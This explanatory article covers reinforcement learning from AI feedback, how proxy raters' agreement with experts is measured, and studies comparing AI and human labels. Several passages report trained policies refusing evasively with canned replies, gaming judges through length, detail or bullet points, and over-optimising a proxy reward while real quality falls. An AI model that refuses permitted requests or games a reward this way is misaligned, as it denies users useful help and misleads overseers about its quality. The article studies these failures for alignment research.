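# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: how well AI raters stand in for human experts

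## What a proxy rater is and how its agreement with experts is measured

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using scores from a second model instead of a person. The model being trained, called the policy, receives a number for each output, called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that score higher. Developers use AI feedback because training requires tens of thousands of scores, and the people best able to give them are few and work slowly.

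### The shortage of expert scores

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to write 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Rewarding the models directly with an expert's scores greatly improved performance on both tasks, but required up to about 100,000 scored outputs. Scoring that many stories at ten minutes each would take a human reader more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The "expert" was a stronger Claude model, so the results indicate how many scores are needed, but not how human experts behave.

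Human experts produce far fewer ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of philosophical and political texts, which experts rated for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities. That is about a hundredth of what one of the training runs above used.

AI safety researchers treat this shortage as part of a wider problem called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, Shlegeris (2024) argues that limited time is a more central difficulty than outputs no human could assess. Given enough time, a person could judge any one of an AI's actions, but there are too many to judge them all this way. The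 practical aim is therefore to get better judgements from the same limited resources per action. He adds that late labels are a problem as well as scarce ones, because training that collects feedback as it goes works worse when the feedback lags.

Researchers use proxy raters when experts can judge each story, proof or research plan, but having them judge enough of them would cost too much. They can still pay experts to score a sample of outputs and measure how far the proxy's scores differ. This check is impossible for tasks that no human can judge, for which researchers have proposed other methods, such as debate between models. The boundary between these cases may move. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that developers could for now simply pay people for answers to most questions of this kind, but that he did not expect this to last.

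### From human feedback to AI feedback

RLAIF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in four steps.

1. The developer takes a model that has already learned to follow instructions from human-written examples, gives it a large set of prompts, and samples two or more outputs for each prompt.
2. Human raters read the outputs for a prompt side by side and mark the one they prefer. Most developers ask for comparisons and not for marks, because raters then need no common scale.
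3. The developer trains a reward model, a network that turns an output into a single number. If outputs A and B receive the numbers a and b, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal numbers mean 50%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that the raters made.
4. The policy writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the model it started as. This step repeats many times.

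Human raters do no further work after making the comparisons. During the updates, the policy learns only from the reward model, which is already a proxy rater, meaning a model that scores outputs in place of the human whose judgement is the real target.

RLAIF makes the human's role in scoring less direct. In one version, a language model makes the comparisons and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022, works this way, with the model following a list of written principles. In another version, the developer drops the separate reward model, and a judge, a language model given grading instructions in words, scores each output while the policy trains. Both versions make scoring cheap, but whose judgement the scores represent depends on how the developer made the proxy.

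### Four ways to make a proxy rater

The simplest way to make a proxy rater is to prompt a general model to choose the better of two outputs or score one out of 100. Such a judge has not been trained on a particular expert's standards. It learned what counts as a good answer from its training text and from earlier preference training. For the latter, developers have relied heavily on crowd workers, who are paid to label data but have no special competence in the subject. If the judge imitates anyone, it imitates these workers, but it can still be useful to an expert. Ye and Benton gave their small model the same grading prompt as the expert model, and its scores correlated positively with the expert model's before any further training.

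A developer can also give the judge written principles or a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output. The judge then stands in for whoever wrote the list. If the writer is an expert, the judge receives only the knowledge that the expert managed to put into words, and only as the judge interprets those words. Raters often follow conventions that no rubric mentions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists unstated conventions and overly literal reading among the possible reasons why judges with a rubric disagreed with human raters, although its data could not separate these causes from several others. Rubrics can also be based on expert verdicts. Ye and Benton had a strong model write them after reading ten outputs with the expert's grading. Even then, the judge learns from the experts only what is in its prompt.

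Fine-tuning on expert scores changes the judge's parameters. The judge trains on outputs and the scores an expert gave them, and learns to predict the scores that expert would give new outputs. The training data don't include the expert's reasons.

Fine-tuning on expert critiques trains the proxy to imitate the expert's reasoning as well as their scores. The expert writes out what is good and bad about an output before scoring it, and the proxy learns to write a similar assessment and derive a score from it. Writing critiques is more work for the expert than scoring alone, so the method is worthwhile only if the proxy learns more from each output.

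Only fine-tuning on scores and fine-tuning on critiques train a judge directly on expert judgements. A judge described as "human-level" in the literature may have been shown only to reproduce crowd workers' choices on everyday chat, which is little evidence of how well it assesses proofs or medical advice.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Researchers who test reward models usually report it for pairs of outputs and call it accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the reference does. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others, because two raters who mostly give that verdict will usually agree even if they barely look at the outputs.

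Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa compares Po, the observed agreement, with Pe, the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

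Suppose an expert and a judge each call half of a set of outputs good and half bad, and they agree on 80% of them. By chance, both would say "good" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of outputs and "bad" on another 25%, so chance agreement (Pe) is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Now suppose that the expert and the judge each say "good" 90% of the time and agree on 85% of outputs. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Raw agreement is higher than before, but kappa is much lower. Of 1,000 outputs, the expert calls 100 bad, and the judge flags 25 of those, compared with the 10 expected if it assigned its "bad" verdicts at random. Used as a source of reward, this judge would reward three in four of the outputs the expert calls bad.

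The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two veterinary specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18 because only one of those agreements was a "no". When the researchers altered the table so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. Kappas from sets with different mixes of verdicts are therefore hard to compare, and Kowalska and colleagues warn that the customary labels for ranges of kappa, such as "fair" and "good", are somewhat arbitrary.

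*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, raw agreement ran from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason for the gap, cannot explain all of it. With two equally common verdicts, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the humans called a tie, while the kappa seems to include those pairs, in which case ties explain a good part of the difference. A claim of "85% agreement with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outputs the calculation left out.

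The same experiments show that a judge's agreement with itself is no substitute for agreement with experts. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same pairs, both gave nearly the same verdicts, with a reliability of at least 0.95, but both markedly favoured answers because of their position in the pair. A good result on one task also may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a set of problems with objectively right or wrong answers.

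Basic kappa suits ratings with only a few categories. For scores on a long scale, researchers use correlations. A rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the outputs, regardless of the scores themselves. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A judge that agrees with the expert on the order of 80% of pairs and disagrees on the other 20% therefore has a tau of 0.6. If an expert gives three essays 50, 60 and 70, and a judge gives them 80, 85 and 95, the rank correlation is 1 even though the two never give the same mark.

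For training, relative scores often matter more than absolute ones. Many algorithms use only an output's advantage, which is how its score compares with those of other outputs for the same prompt, so a judge that scores every output 20 points too high does no harm. But a correlation across outputs from different prompts can overstate a proxy's quality, because both raters may give high marks to everything written for the easy prompts even if the proxy can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt. Ye and Benton avoid this by correlating the two raters' advantages within each prompt and averaging over prompts. They use Pearson's correlation, which reflects the size of differences as well as the order. They needed on the order of 1,000 samples to measure it cleanly, more than many groups of experts would supply.

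### Expert–expert agreement as the yardstick

Because experts disagree with one another, a proxy's agreement with them is hard to interpret unless we know how well another expert would agree with them on the same outputs. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific literature surveys, reports a kappa of 0.65 between its judge and human experts, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves and about zero for random scores. The judge therefore comes close to replacing a human expert on that task. A kappa of 0.65 would have looked poor in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where the average between humans was 0.80 over 1,994 items. In that study, 27 of 54 judges met its standard for human-level agreement.

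Agreement between judges and humans must be measured the same way as agreement among humans, which researchers do not always ensure. The average of three people's ratings is easier to match than any one person's, because averaging cancels individual quirks. In an example from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges scored above humans when the judges were compared with the human average and the humans with each other. When both were compared one to one, the correlation was 0.42 between judges and humans and 0.47 between humans. On two more subjective rubrics, the judges reached only 58% and 66% of the human level. The choice of reference can distort results even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a study whose judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%.

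Formal tests compare a model's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the missing person did, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. A model that passes against at least half of the annotators may replace them. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impossible. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) removes that requirement. It draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one label for the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default it allows a 10% rise in disagreement. If the human panel has an agreement score of 0.60, the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule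 out chance. Across 18 judges and 20 datasets, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95, still under half. The test compares the model with a typical member of the pool of annotators, so a pass against crowd workers justifies replacing only a crowd worker.

A judge may agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still make errors that no expert makes. Suppose two experts and a judge label 1,000 outputs as right or wrong, and every pair among the three agrees on 800. The experts disagree on 200, and the judge sides with each of them on 100 of those. The judge therefore differs from both experts on 100 of the outputs where they agree. Those 100 could be spread across all kinds of outputs, or they could all be long, confident answers that both experts call wrong and the judge calls right. The agreement figures would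 be the same in either case.

There is evidence that judges tend to make the same errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, judges agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was correct about as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80), but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* likewise found that judges of different kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Adding judges to a panel therefore helps less than it appears to. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)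 ≈ 3.5.

### Agreement on a fixed set and the result of training

All these measures use an existing set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. Each update makes the policy produce more of what the proxy scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of outputs, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer push the policy steadily towards that answer.

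There is still good reason to measure agreement. Ye and Benton show that, to a first approximation, a small training step changes the average expert score in proportion to the average product of the expert's score and the proxy's advantage. If proxy and expert scores correlate positively on the policy's current outputs, the step should raise the expert's average score. This approximation covers only one step. After many steps the policy's outputs are different, and a correlation measured at the start no longer describes them. For the same reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* cautions that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when its prompts and outputs differ substantially from those in training. Long training can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's falls.

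Benchmark results fit this account. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, found that a model's accuracy on the test is a useful guide to how well it picks the best of several finished outputs. For RLHF, the paper describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same policy under the same settings, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The two judges' accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

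Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' reasons. On one of the benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that did not match the reference explanation, such as praise for bullet points where the real difference was empathy, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy rewarded for bullet points will learn to write them. This explanation is plausible, but another model, Gemini 3 Pro, both prepared the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. The evidence that the policies improved or collapsed also comes from benchmarks, so we don't know how human experts would have rated their answers.

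## AI labels against human labels in summarisation and chat

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups trained policies on AI labels, and most of them asked people to rate the results. They worked mainly on summaries and everyday chat, where almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. The raters were mostly crowd workers, students or hired annotators, not experts, and the models that produced the labels, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. A group at Google concluded that AI feedback can match human feedback, and the other experiments help show how widely that conclusion applies.

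### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the first chat assistant trained on a model's preferences. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from crowd workers' labels and often answered sensitive questions with a canned "I can't answer that" because the workers had rewarded evasion. The researchers wanted to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without using any human labels of harm.

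Training had two stages. In the first, a helpful assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle picked at random from a written list of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with one principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers became the label, so if it gave the first answer 70%, the reward model was trained to predict 70% rather than a certain win. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

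The first RLAIF experiment replaced human judgement only on harmlessness, for which the feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons. The researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on the mixture.

To test whether models could make such judgements, Bai and colleagues wrote 438 pairs of answers and ranked each pair themselves. Large models that reasoned step by step before choosing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the reward models.

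Crowd workers then compared the finished policies in conversations where two models answered at every turn and the worker picked the better answer. The researchers used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to compute Elo scores, which rate models by their wins and losses against each other, as in chess. The policies trained with AI labels for harm were significantly more harmless than the policy trained with human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness.

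The test favoured the AI labels, though. When two answers were equally harmless, the workers in these comparisons had instructions to choose one that explained itself over one that dodged the question. The rival policy had learned from earlier labels, made by workers who had no such instruction and probably rewarded dodging. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the rival's harmlessness score fell late in training because the policy was becoming increasingly evasive. The experiment therefore can't show whether the feedback model judged harm better than crowd workers would have under the new instruction. It does show that, with AI labels, a developer can change the standard by rewriting the principles, without paying for a new round of labelling.

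The researchers also found that training for too long made policies respond harshly to harmful prompts or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, but the researchers judged this only by reading samples themselves.

### A direct comparison of the two kinds of label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the Constitutional AI experiments had not directly compared human and AI feedback. They made that comparison by training two policies in nearly the same way, one on human labels and one on AI labels.

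The study used three tasks. In the first, the policy summarised Reddit posts, and the human labels came from 92,000 comparisons between summaries that OpenAI had collected. The other two tasks, helpful chat and harmless chat, used conversations published by Anthropic, with more than 40,000 comparisons for each. Human annotators had picked the more informative and honest reply for helpful chat and the safer reply for harmless chat. The AI labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model that could follow instructions but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The policy was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

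The labelling procedure ran as follows.

1. A preamble tells the labeller about the task. It either simply asks which response is better or gives detailed instructions like those for human annotators. A few worked examples may follow.
2. The labeller reads the text and the two candidate responses, and writes out its reasoning about their quality.
3. The researchers add this reasoning to the prompt, ask for the preferred response, and read off the probabilities that the labeller gives to "1" and "2" as its next word. Rescaled to sum to one, these form a graded label such as 0.6 to 0.4.
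4. The researchers repeat the procedure with the two responses in the opposite order and average the two labels.

The last step corrects for position bias by averaging the labeller's preferences over both orders of the responses. On the summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. If a labeller always gives 80% to the response that comes first, response A gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other. The average is 50%, which removes the bias but gives no information about which response is better. If the labeller instead gives A 90% in first place and 40% in second, the average is 65%, which still favours A because of its content.

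Lee and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels by the formula

z = (1/D) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ]

where D is the number of pairs, Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the labeller gives to response j in pair i, and hᵢ is the response that the human chose. The bracket counts 1 if the labeller's likelier response is the human's choice and 0 if it isn't. This is the raw agreement of the previous section, with no correction for chance, which is 50% here. A label of 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one of 0.99 to 0.01, although the reward model treats them very differently.

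With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpful-chat pairs and 72.1% of harmless-chat pairs. On summaries, agreement fell to 73.8% with the mid-sized PaLM 2 Small and 62.7% with Extra-Small. The wording of the prompt mattered less than model size. Asking the model to write out its reasoning usually raised agreement by one or two percentage points, while worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

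The researchers compare the 78% with an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in the same summary dataset. By that comparison, the labeller does as well as a person. But they measured the labeller only on pairs where the annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier. If the human estimate covers all pairs, the comparison overstates how well the labeller does relative to people. The researchers give no rate of agreement between humans for the two chat tasks.

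### Training on the labels

Lee and colleagues used the AI labels in two ways. In the standard version, they trained one policy with the graded AI labels and another with human labels, following the usual RLHF steps for both.

In the second version, direct RLAIF, a labeller replaced the reward model and rated each new output from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each, rather than taking the most likely one: s = Σ i × P(i). A labeller that gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each thus produces a score of 7.5. They then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1. Direct RLAIF avoids a weakness of the standard version, whose reward model has learned only from outputs of the initial policy. However, the labeller must run throughout training, so they used the Extra-Small model for it.

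Human raters then ranked the outputs of the different policies without ties. Three people rated each of roughly 2,000 sets of outputs, and they agreed with one another reasonably well. The table shows how often the raters preferred the first policy to the second. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning, and the figures in brackets are the researchers' estimates of the results if the answers had been equally long.

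| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels over baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels over baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

In the uncorrected figures, no difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. For harmless chat, the raters marked each answer on its own as harmless or harmful. They rated 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on AI labels. Here the AI-label policy's lead over the human-label policy was significant, and it grew slightly after the correction for length.

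A harmless answer need not be useful, however. Bai and colleagues note that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless. Such answers would count fully towards the harmlessness rate, so we can't tell from the 88% whether the policy declined politely, explained itself or simply said less. The human labels for this task may also have been poor training data. A reward model trained on them predicted only 72.1% of further human labels, the lowest figure for human feedback on any of the three tasks.

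Direct RLAIF did at least as well as the standard version. Raters preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time and its chat answers 66% of the time. In the chat experiment, the initial policy improved with feedback from an exact copy of itself.

### Why the policies tied although the labels differed

PaLM 2 Large's labels differed from the human labels on 22% of summary pairs and 31% of helpful-chat pairs, yet the policies trained with AI labels and those trained with human labels performed about equally well. This can happen for several reasons.

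Part of the disagreement is noise in the human labels. Suppose that most people would prefer one response in every pair, and that each annotator picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree on 75% of pairs, the middle of the range for human annotators, q is about 0.85. A labeller that picks the majority's response with probability p agrees with a single annotator with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If that agreement is 78%, p is about 0.90. A labeller that disagrees with individual annotators on 22% of pairs may therefore disagree with the majority on only 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real pairs differ in difficulty and real errors are not independent.

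The reward model also averages over many labels. If people always prefer summaries that state the writer's question, but a labeller picks the wrong summary at random 30% of the time, the reward model learns that such summaries win 70% of comparisons. By the formula in the previous section, that is a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. With labels that are right 90% of the time, the lead would be 2.2 points. In both cases, the better kind of summary scores higher and the policy moves towards it, so random mistakes weaken the reward but don't reverse it.

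Much of what the policies learned was to write longer summaries, which is also easy to learn from either kind of label. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, those of the human-label policy 161 and those of the AI-label policy 164. People tend to prefer longer summaries. At equal length, the estimated win rate over the baseline fell from 73% to 61% for the human-label policy and from 71% to 59% for the AI-label policy, which removed more than half of each policy's margin above 50%.

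Lee and colleagues also trained a policy on labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which disagreed with the human labels on 37% of pairs. Raters preferred its summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller, but the difference was not significant. After the correction for length, both win rates were 59%. The correction is rough, but a labeller that agreed with the human labels much less often seems to have produced a nearly equally good policy.

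Raters can prefer two policies equally often even when their summaries differ. In some cases, the researchers found that the human-label policy invented a plausible detail, such as the age of the person who wrote the post, and the AI-label policy did not. They also found that the AI-label policy sometimes wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences. A follow-up with 70 summaries was too small to confirm either pattern. If both are real, the AI-label policy would win some comparisons on accuracy and lose others on fluency.

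Reward model accuracy was a poor guide to these results. Models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on every task: 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful chat and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmless chat. The human-label models had an advantage because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. In another experiment, the researchers compared two AI labelling prompts. The prompt whose labels agreed better with human labels produced the better policy, although its reward model was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). They caution that two policies are too few to support a general rule.

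Averaging does not remove consistent errors. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where such errors could do serious harm.

### GPT-4's agreement with students

Raters for the summary and chat datasets in the Google experiments had to choose between two answers. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) allowed ties when they checked the labels for a much broader AI-feedback dataset. They collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the ratings consistent, they showed GPT-4 all four answers to an instruction at once, gave it a written description of each score, and had it explain its ratings.

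The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three undergraduate and graduate students on 400 pairs of answers, 100 from their own dataset and 100 from each of three chat benchmarks. Each student independently marked every pair as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with a single student on 59.7% of pairs on average, and any two students agreed with each other on 54.7% to 58.1%. The researchers put chance agreement at 33% because there were three possible verdicts.

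The 59.7% came from a harder test than the 78% for summaries in the Google study, because the tasks varied more, a tie against a narrow win counted as a disagreement, and the pairs on which people were unsure were still included. GPT-4 agreed with the students slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict more often than with individual students, at 68.6%. The researchers take this to mean that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones, but some increase is to be expected with any majority. A fairer comparison is how often each student agreed with the majority of the other three judges, including GPT-4. Those rates were between 60.3% and 63.3%, still lower than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore a good stand-in for a student, but these results don't show how it would compare with an expert.

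Cui and colleagues used their dataset to train a chat model by RLAIF, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on the result with the students' majority verdicts on 266 pairs. The model's average win rate over three benchmarks was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. The differences on individual benchmarks were larger, but they mostly cancelled out in the average. GPT-4 put the win rate at 57.1% on one benchmark, where the students put it at 68.1%, and at 61.0% on another, where the students put it at 46.3%.

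GPT-4 and the students disagreed most clearly on coding, mathematics and logic problems, where GPT-4 gave fewer ties and more losses. The researchers then asked an expert labeller to work out the correct answers. When only correctness counted, the results closely matched the students' verdicts. These studies rarely used an expert to settle a disagreement between an AI judge and lay raters.

### When the critic is stronger than the teacher

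Many open-source developers adopted AI feedback after 2022 and reported large gains from it. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned where the gains came from. Developers usually trained a base model first to imitate a teacher model's answers, and then on a critic model's preferences. In popular datasets the teacher was often GPT-3.5, while the critic was the stronger GPT-4.

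When a policy first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then learns from GPT-4's preferences, the training method changes and the source model changes to a stronger one. GPT-4's preferences show which answers GPT-4 rates highly, which the policy could not have learned from GPT-3.5. If the policy improves in the second step, either change could be the reason. To separate their effects, the imitation step must also use GPT-4.

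Sharma and colleagues compared AI feedback with imitation alone, using one fixed set of prompts and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For AI feedback, they used 10% of the prompts for imitation and the other 90% for preferences, and trained the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. For imitation alone, they used all the prompts. They scored each policy by how often its answers beat those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 instructions, as judged by the critic, the same model that had labelled the preference pairs. This should have favoured AI feedback, since the policy was trained towards the preferences that the test measured.

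When models first imitated GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude typically raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation alone. But a Llama model with 7 billion parameters gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. Base models that only imitated answers from GPT-4 or Claude matched or beat the policies trained with AI feedback. When a policy had first imitated GPT-4, feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing.

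To explain how imitation could win on a test of preferences, the researchers built a toy problem with 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other learned from 500,000 comparisons between the student's own answers, labelled using the true ranking. The second policy improved on the student but stayed well below the first, because the comparisons contained hardly any very good answers. Optimising the learned reward more strongly would not have helped in practice, since the reward model was imperfect outside its training data and the policy could exploit its mistakes. Even perfectly accurate labels can therefore be a poor way to improve a policy when the answers being compared are poor.

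The base model also mattered. Llama 7B reached a 45.0% win rate when trained on preferences over its own answers and 47.6% when trained on preferences over Mistral 7B's answers. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed little, so the researchers suspect that some models are less able to benefit from this kind of training.

Sharma and colleagues allow that AI feedback may still do better than imitation if the comparisons include enough good answers and the labels are accurate. Developers may also want it for purposes their test did not cover, such as safety. Nor do they conclude that imitation can replace human feedback. People find it hard to write detailed, well-informed answers at scale but can recognise them, so human preferences may reflect a higher standard than human-written examples meet. A strong language model has no comparable difficulty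 with writing, and reading two long answers may even take more computation than writing one.

Their main experiments used GPT-4 and Claude as judges instead of people. A judge may favour answers in its own style, which would help a policy that had imitated it. The results are good evidence that earlier work overestimated the effect of AI feedback on tests with AI judges, but they are weak evidence of how people would rate the answers.

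The critique also doesn't undermine the finding that AI labels did as well as human labels. Both policies in the Google study started from the same baseline, so a weak baseline could inflate both of their win rates against it without favouring either policy. The critique applies more strongly to the 71% win rate over the baseline for summaries, because the labeller was much larger than the policy and nobody tested whether training the policy to imitate the labeller's summaries would have worked as well. Direct RLAIF for helpful chat is the best counterexample to the critique, because the labeller was no stronger than the policy it trained and human raters still preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time.

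### Preferred answers that satisfied fewer people

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent, in *HRLAIF*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model in Chinese and English on 18,500 prompts that ranged from open questions to mathematics. GPT-3.5 compared the answers in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, they judged the AI labels correct for 78% of the open questions, but only 56% of the mathematics problems and 48% of the multiple-choice questions, the last being about the same as chance.

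Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how GPT-3.5 scored answers. It couldn't solve all of the problems, and it tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers even when instructed to put correctness first. A policy trained on such labels will write in more detail whether or not the detail is true.

The reward model correctly predicted up to 85% of the labels in its held-out set, but this accuracy did not reveal the problem because the labels came from GPT-3.5, which matched human verdicts on only 58.6% of pairs overall. High accuracy meant that the reward model reproduced GPT-3.5's labels well, including the mistaken ones.

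An outside team of about 20 annotators then rated answers to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They compared each trained policy's answer with the baseline's and marked every answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preference over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.9% | – |
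| AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| AI labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| AI labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Labels with checked answers, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, the annotators preferred the policy's answers to the baseline's, yet they found fewer of them satisfactory. The researchers' reading of the cases suggests that extra detail improved answers that were already right but introduced errors into others. When asked for the final cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, all the models gave the right total, but the trained policies won the comparison because they also wrote out the calculation. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the baseline gave it in a few words, while the policy trained with AI labels added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

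*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found a more general inconsistency. When raters score two answers individually and also rank them against each other, the scores and the ranking disagree for 60% of comparisons, among both humans and AI raters. A rater's preference for one answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is good, or even that the same rater would score it higher. The Google study relied on rankings for summaries and helpful chat, so it could have missed a decline like the one the Tencent team found.

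The fall from 62.9% to 58.3% is a drop from 151 satisfactory answers to 140 in a set of 240, which chance could plausibly produce. The breakdown into 12 categories is even weaker evidence, because one answer moves a category by five points. The decline is more credible, however, because satisfaction fell at each of the three checkpoints in turn, and the model's average score on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

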